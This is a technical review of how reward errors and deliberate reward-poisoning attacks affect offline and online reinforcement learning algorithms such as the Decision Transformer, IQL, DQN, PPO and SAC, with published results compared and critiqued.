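A Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the last few states, actions and returns-to-go. The return-to-go is the sum of recorded rewards from a given step to the end of the run. After training, a user specifies a high return, and the network chooses actions like those that preceded such returns in the data. It does not learn to estimate values, so none of its own estimates enter its training targets.

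Like any Monte Carlo return, the return-to-go includes every later false reward, but much of the noise cancels over a long run. If the true reward is 3 on each of 1,000 steps, the total observed under Yang and colleagues' random corruption averages 2,100, with a standard deviation of about 300. The standard deviation is one seventh of the average for the total, but more than four times the average for a single reward. The return-to-go can therefore still distinguish a good run from a bad one when most individual rewards carry little information.

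Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, compared the Decision Transformer with several bootstrapped methods under the same random reward corruption. They were mainly interested in small datasets, so they kept only 10% of the recorded runs for the three robots, or about 20,000 to 33,000 transitions per robot. For Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, they kept 1% of the expert demonstrations, or 10,000 transitions per task. They left the Kitchen datasets whole because one of them has only 3,680 transitions. The table gives average scores with corrupted rewards.

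| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, all data | 28.7 | 37.2 | 60.4 | 52.3 |
| Three robots, 10% of runs | 10.6 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Kitchen | 36.3 | 0.5 | 46.3 | 44.6 |
| Adroit, 1% of runs | 69.7 | −0.1 | 39.1 | 83.8 |

The Decision Transformer averaged 50.9 over the nine smaller datasets, and Robust IQL averaged 34.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that bootstrapped methods are weak when data are limited. Their own Robust Decision Transformer reached 63.5. It randomly drops parts of its inputs during training, gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly, and replaces suspicious rewards with its own predictions.

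Almost all of the 16-point gap between the Decision Transformer and Robust IQL comes from Adroit, and corrupted rewards are probably not the reason. Robust IQL averaged 38.1 on Adroit when the states were corrupted, 39.6 when the actions were corrupted and 39.1 when the rewards were corrupted. If reward errors were lowering its score, it should have scored higher with corrupted states or actions, where the rewards were correct. Behaviour cloning, which ignores the rewards, also did much better than Robust IQL, as one would expect when there are expert demonstrations to copy.

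Some of the gap comes from architecture. When Xu and colleagues gave Robust IQL a transformer for its policy and left its value networks unchanged, its results improved considerably, most of all on Adroit. The same change did not help the uncertainty-weighted version of MSG. In Kitchen, the Decision Transformer relied more on past steps than on the return-to-go, so corrupted rewards could do it little harm.

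Limited data did not always favour the Decision Transformer either. Xu and colleagues also used 2% of two other sets of robot recordings, again about 20,000 transitions per robot. With false rewards, Robust IQL scored 44.6 on medium-quality runs and the Decision Transformer scored 45.1. On expert runs, Robust IQL scored 52.1 and the Decision Transformer 50.2.

With the full robot recordings, Robust IQL, which uses bootstrapping, scored eight points higher than the Decision Transformer when rewards were corrupted, but 19 points lower when states were corrupted. Each corrupted state in these recordings is also the next state of the previous transition, so it enters a bootstrapped target. The Decision Transformer can also use earlier states to make up for a corrupted one.

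Gaps of this size should be read cautiously, because the same method scored very differently in the two studies. CQL scored 57.6 in Yang and colleagues' full-data test and 37.2 in Xu and colleagues', although both tests used the same robots, type of recordings and reward corruption. Xu and colleagues trained the bootstrapped methods for a third as many steps as Yang and colleagues did, and they acknowledge that Robust IQL may need more training on the full data.

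### Good policies from useless rewards

All of these comparisons judge a learner by the true return of its policy. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this return can be high even when the rewards in the dataset contain no useful information. They replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods: IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer, and two provably pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI.

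On several datasets for the hopping robot, ATAC trained on these wrong rewards did better than both the recorded behaviour and behaviour cloning. In a few cases it did better than when trained on the true rewards. The policies also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of pessimism and the way people collect data. Suppose every reward is zero, γ = 0.99, and a pessimistic learner assigns a value of −100 to any situation outside the data. A policy that stays within the data forever is worth 0, while one that leaves after ten steps is worth 0.99¹⁰ × (−100), or about −90, so the learner learns to stay. The recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so staying within them requires staying upright. Longer runs also tend to have higher true returns, which Li and colleagues call a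 length bias.

The same reasoning can work with negated rewards. If each step appears to bring −0.5, staying within the data forever is worth −50, but leaving after ten steps is worth about −95. The docking robot, by contrast, ended its run early when its sensor made every cleaning step appear to bring a negative reward, because nothing penalized the end of a run. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the final transitions from the hopping and walking data when they used wrong rewards. If those transitions had remained, a fall would have stopped the negative rewards, and the robot could have learned to fall.

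Bootstrapping is part of this protection. It carries the low value at the edge of the data back to earlier states, so a learner can avoid a situation many steps before it arises. Behaviour cloning copies individual actions without accounting for where they lead. In a small grid world, cloning failed because many recorded runs touched lava or never reached the goal. A pessimistic bootstrapped learner solved the same task with all three kinds of wrong reward.

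The effect also appeared in 15 tasks where a robot arm must reach a goal, such as pushing an object into place. Random and negated rewards generally gave the longer, failed runs higher observed returns, but ATAC and PSPI still usually succeeded at least as often as behaviour cloning. In the data, a success counted as a state in which the robot could remain forever, while failed runs stopped after 500 steps, so the pessimistic learners favoured success. IQL's success rate declined gently as the rewards became less accurate.

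A good policy therefore does not prove that its values are accurate. With zero rewards, the values give no basis for preferring fast movement to slow movement, and with negated rewards they are higher for slow movement. The policy can still earn a high true return if the data contain mostly good behaviour. As long as the policy stays within the data, a reward error could grow at every backup without affecting that return.

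The protection depends on the dataset. The recordings of the running robot all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias, and most learners trained on them with wrong rewards did no better than behaviour cloning. The more varied recordings of the hopping and walking robots allow many ways of staying within the data, some of them poor, and wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than true ones. Yang and colleagues used the same type of recordings for their main tests, so staying within the data probably explains less of those scores. It could explain more of their results on recordings that were half expert behaviour, where CQL and IQL both averaged about 94 despite the false rewards. Behaviour cloning averaged 70 on those recordings and reached 98 with the walking robot.

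Pessimism doesn't always protect a learner. EDAC and MSG are also pessimistic, but they scored below behaviour cloning when 30% of the rewards were random. Standard IQL takes the lower of two Q-values, which improved its results under most kinds of corruption. With false next states, though, taking the minimum caused the reverse of maximization bias: it repeatedly lowered the targets used for the next estimates, until the values fell far below any realistic level.

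Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method on both true and wrong rewards, to show how much of its score depends on the rewards. If a learner scores 60 with corrupted rewards and 55 with zero rewards, the corrupted rewards have contributed little. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report such runs. A comparison with behaviour cloning is only a partial substitute, because a pessimistic learner can outperform behaviour cloning without any reward information.

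### How much of the gap is due to bootstrapping

Newer work extends these tests but does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the same kinds of corruption to learners that start from a fixed dataset and then continue online. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that IQL and Robust IQL still lose much of their performance when states, or several elements of the data at once, are corrupted. It improves both with an optimizer that looks for network parameters that can shift slightly without changing the loss much. The targets remain bootstrapped, so the improvement again comes from another part of the learner.

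*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of actions with random ones during data collection. Its method outperformed ReBRAC, an established offline method, at every noise level in a cube task. In a large maze, ReBRAC did better at the lower noise levels, and the new method did better at 40%. If the robots carried out these random actions, the recorded rewards were still correct, so the experiment tested how the methods handle poor behaviour in the data, not reward errors.

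The published scores are not clear evidence that bootstrapping causes any of the gap between Robust IQL and the Decision Transformer. In both studies, Robust IQL did better with corrupted rewards when trained on the full robot recordings. On 10% of those recordings, the Decision Transformer led by about six points, which could reflect bootstrapping but also its transformer or its use of past steps. The much larger gap on Adroit seems to come mostly from differences in how well the methods copy an expert from a few demonstrations.

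A modified IQL could separate these causes. At a weight of 0.5, the lopsided error becomes ordinary squared error, and V becomes the average value of the recorded actions. On recordings of a single policy, the bootstrapped target and the discounted Monte Carlo return then estimate the same quantity. Researchers could train IQL with each target on clean, corrupted and zero rewards, keeping the networks and the imitation step the same. They would also need to compare the learned values with the true returns of the recorded policy, because an error in the values might not show up in the final scores.

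## Deliberately corrupted rewards during online training

Random errors affect good and bad actions alike, so they often leave the best policy unchanged, as they did in the offline robot tests. An attacker can choose which states and actions get false rewards. A few such errors can make a bad policy the best one under the observed rewards, even if the average error over all training steps is small.

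Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much deliberately corrupted rewards harm deep reinforcement learning agents that train by interacting with a task. Their attacker did not know which algorithm the agent used. It could alter only a small share of the rewards, and both the size of each error and the total error in an episode were limited.

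### How a small average error can reverse a task

In their version of Mountain Car, the agent receives −1 per step and an episode ends after at most 200 steps. A car that never reaches the goal scores −200, while a good policy scores about −100. One attack lowered the reward by up to 2.5 whenever the agent chose the action that a competent policy would choose, with a total reduction of at most 200 per episode. The observed rewards for a good run could then add up to −100 − 200 = −300, while a run that avoided all the competent actions still scored −200. Ignoring discounting, the agent would therefore maximize its observed reward by never reaching the goal.

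The attacker falsified rewards on at most 4% of the 80,000 training steps, so the average error was at most 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1 per step. If the attacker had spread the same total error evenly, each reward would have been between −1.1 and −0.9, and the shortest run would still have been the best. The tabular bounds on lost return account for the difference between concentrated and evenly spread errors because they depend on the largest error in any mean reward, not the average error over training.

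The attacker needs few false rewards because the agent soon stops taking the penalized actions. When Xu and colleagues removed the limit on the number of false rewards in Mountain Car, the number per training period still fell towards zero.

By then, every reward on the agent's usual path is correct, so its values for that path can be correct too. The agent has lost at least half its score, but bootstrapping has no reward error to propagate back along the path. The remaining errors are in the values of actions the agent no longer tries. A Monte Carlo learner that had learned to avoid the same actions would have the same problem.

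These learners evidently did not clip rewards. If they had clipped them to between −1 and 1, as DQN does on Atari, a false reward of −3.5 in Mountain Car would have become −1, the true reward, and the attack would have had no effect. Clipping would not stop an attacker who raised the rewards for bad actions instead.

### Damage by algorithm

Xu and colleagues trained a dueling DQN and a double dueling DQN, which adds Double DQN's target, on four tasks with a few discrete actions. On four simulated robots, they trained DDPG, TD3, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and PPO. DDPG extends Q-learning to continuous actions by training a policy network to find the action with the highest estimated value, and TD3 and SAC refine this approach.

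They plotted most of their results but reported the following as numbers. "Targeted" errors penalize the actions of a competent policy, while "random" errors add the same amount at randomly chosen steps.

| Learner | Task | False rewards | Clean score | Score with false rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | Mountain Car | Targeted, up to 4% of steps | −101 | −200 |
| Double dueling DQN | Acrobot | Targeted, up to 2% of steps | −101 | −500 |
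| DDPG | HalfCheetah | Random, 1% of steps | 9,341 | 6,622 |
| TD3 | HalfCheetah | Random, 1% of steps | 9,610 | 7,694 |
| TD3 | Hopper | Random, 1% of steps | 3,502 | 3,482 |
| SAC | Hopper | Random, 1% of steps | 3,496 | 3,355 |
| PPO | Swimmer | Targeted, under different limits | 30.1 | −2.2 |

PPO's scores are averages over training. The other scores are those of the best policy found at any time during training, and the clean scores for the two DQN variants come from separate runs. The lowest possible score is −500 in Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line, and −200 in Mountain Car. The two DQN variants therefore never found a policy that scored above the minimum.

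Scores this low can't show whether bootstrapping amplifies reward errors. In Mountain Car, the best policy for the observed rewards already earns the lowest possible score, so bootstrapping could not have lowered the score further. A more informative test would use false rewards that favour a mediocre policy and check whether DQN scores lower than that policy.

The table also doesn't show which algorithms are more vulnerable, because the DQN variants faced targeted errors and the learners on the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots faced random ones. The plotted results do include targeted attacks on the robots, but the limit on total error per episode was 0.67 to 2 times the gap between the best and worst scores on the discrete tasks and only 0.5 to 0.67 times that gap on the robots. Greater damage to the DQN variants could therefore be due to looser limits instead of more bootstrapping.

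### What PPO and SAC can show

SAC bootstraps much as DQN does. PPO also relies partly on learned values, so it is not a perfect control, but if the same attack reduced the performance of PPO and the DQN variants equally, bootstrapping would be a less likely cause.

Xu and colleagues attacked PPO only in Swimmer, which they did not use to test the DQN variants. In a separate comparison, PPO's score fell from 30.1 to −2.2 when the attacker could add errors with a root mean square of 1 per step. Without the attack, PPO earned only about 0.03 per step, so the errors could be more than 30 times the average reward. The result shows that a policy-gradient learner can fail completely, but it doesn't show that a small attack budget is enough to cause this.

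In the main tests, which had tighter limits, penalizing the actions of a competent policy lowered PPO's score too. Another attack penalized every action that an arbitrary policy would not take. It failed against PPO in Swimmer and against the double dueling DQN in Acrobot, so learners that bootstrap less were not the only ones to resist it.

Predictions that Xu and colleagues made before running their experiments provide better evidence about the cause. They assumed that a learner finds the best policy for the observed rewards and spends little time on actions that look bad. From these assumptions, and without mentioning bootstrapping, they correctly predicted which errors would be harmless.

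In CartPole, for example, they gave the agent a bonus for each action that matched an arbitrary policy. An agent that balances the pole for 500 steps would match such a policy on roughly half of them and collect about 250 bonuses. The arbitrary policy drops the pole after a few steps and collects far fewer. The bonuses should therefore leave the best policy unchanged, and they had no effect on the score at any size tested. Penalties for actions that did not match led to very low scores.

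The sign of random errors mattered similarly in Acrobot, where the reward is −1 per step. Adding a positive amount to the reward at random steps made longer episodes more attractive, and the dueling DQN's policies became much worse as the amount grew. With negative amounts, it could still learn an optimal policy. This suggests that bootstrapping does not simply magnify every reward error, since one would then expect harm in both cases.

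The results in HalfCheetah do not fit this explanation. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so adding a constant at random steps changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The best policy stays the same, yet DDPG lost 29% of its score and TD3 lost 20%. Noise from the false rewards could have caused these losses, and bootstrapping could have made the noise more harmful.

But noise does not fully explain the losses either. If each error was as large as the limits allowed, the noise had a standard deviation of about 4 in HalfCheetah, where the average reward was about 9 per step, and about 2.5 in Hopper, where the average was about 3.5. That makes the noise larger relative to the reward in Hopper, but TD3 and SAC lost 4% or less there. Neither PPO nor a Monte Carlo learner was tested with the same random errors in HalfCheetah, so the losses in HalfCheetah could come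 from amplification, ordinary sensitivity to noise or variation between runs.

### A trained DQN with most of its layers frozen

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a stronger attacker, who can see the learner's current estimates and choose each false reward accordingly. For tabular Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues prove that even this attacker can't push the learned values more than Δ/(1 − γ) from the true ones in the long run, where Δ is the largest error allowed in any reward. This is the same limit as for a constant sensor bias.

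Errors below a certain size also can't change the final policy. Suppose the best action in every state leads the alternatives by at least g. An attacker can lower its value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise a rival's by the same amount, so the best action stays ahead if

Δ < (1 − γ)g/2

In a five-state example with γ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.0069, far below the 0.1 penalty for each move. With the same lead and γ = 0.99, the threshold would be ten times smaller. Longer horizons make it easier for small errors to change a policy because the errors accumulate over more steps.

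Seeing the learner's estimates mainly helps an attacker work faster. With a fixed pattern of false rewards, the number of steps needed to impose the attacker's policy grew exponentially with the number of states. When the false rewards responded to the learner's estimates, the number grew roughly linearly, because the attacker could lead the agent to states it would otherwise seldom visit. The learner also used a step size of 0.9, so one false reward could almost completely overwrite an old estimate, as it could in a Monte Carlo table with the same step size.

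Zhang and colleagues also trained a DQN on CartPole until it kept the pole upright for all 200 steps, then let the attacker alter the rewards while training continued. The DQN's performance fell much faster than when they subtracted 1.1 from every reward. Subtracting 1.1 already makes dropping the pole the best policy, because it turns each +1 into −0.1, so the comparison mostly measures how quickly the agent unlearns what it knew.

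They froze every layer of the DQN except the last, because the attacker's policy took the DQN's parameters as input and freezing most of them kept this input small. During the attack, the DQN was therefore a linear learner using features from earlier deep learning. A false reward in one state could still change the values of other states, but it couldn't change the features.

The experiment shows that false rewards can ruin a good policy by changing only the network's last layer. It doesn't test whether false rewards would also make a network learn poorer features, which is one way bootstrapping might do extra harm in deep networks. A fully trainable network might deteriorate faster because it can fit the false rewards more closely, or more slowly because it can better separate the affected states from the others. The experiment also didn't include a learner without bootstrapping for comparison.

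### Leading an agent to a chosen policy

In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) tried to make agents follow a particular policy, not just a bad one, by lowering the reward when the agent's action differed from the target policy's. The table shows how far the agents' actions were from the target policy's during training with clean rewards and with false ones. For the DQN variants, this is the share of steps on which the two actions differed. For DDPG and SAC, it is the average distance between the two actions, as a share of the largest possible distance.

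| Learner and task | Arbitrary target | Medium-quality target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dueling DQN, Acrobot | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Dueling DQN, CartPole | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

In Acrobot, the agent took the action chosen by the arbitrary target policy on 98% of steps, although the reward error averaged only 0.10 per step. Each individual error was large, at 5 times the size of the usual reward. The false rewards moved every learner towards every target, but all four learners bootstrap, and each had a different task. The results therefore confirm that a small average error can change a policy a great deal, but they do not show that bootstrapping is responsible.

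Xu and Singh also stopped some attacks partway through training. The agents were slow to move away from actions close to the target's, because they rarely tried other actions and so received few correct rewards for them. This resembles the lack of corrective feedback in bootstrapped learning, but any learner that seldom explores would have the same difficulty.

Newer results do not show greater damage to Q-learning either. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that tabular Q-learning scored 266.0 in a small grid world with clean rewards and 264.1 when it faced an attacker trained against it. In a 3D environment, PPO scored 123.5 with clean rewards and between 83.5 and 117.9 with false ones. PPO lost more, but the tasks and attacks were too different for a direct comparison.

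*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to look at the task before the algorithm. Its result covers no-regret learners, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, in decision processes where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If an attacker can make a target policy clearly the best by changing only the rewards for other actions, a budget that becomes negligible relative to the length of training is enough to attack any such learner successfully, whether or not it bootstraps.

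If the features do not allow such a change, an attack with that budget can fail even against a standard, unprotected learner. Suppose the three actions in a state are described by a single feature with values 0, 0.5 and 1, so that their estimated rewards are 0, 0.5w and w. No weight w makes the middle action better than both of the others, so false rewards can't make the learner clearly prefer it. A table with a separate entry for each action has no such restriction, so function approximation can also prevent an attacker from imposing some policies.

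Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied their test to deep reinforcement learning tasks, using approximate linear features learned for each one, and report that it predicted which tasks were hard to attack. They caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original tasks. DQN also has no general no-regret guarantee, so it could perform worse than the altered rewards alone would explain.
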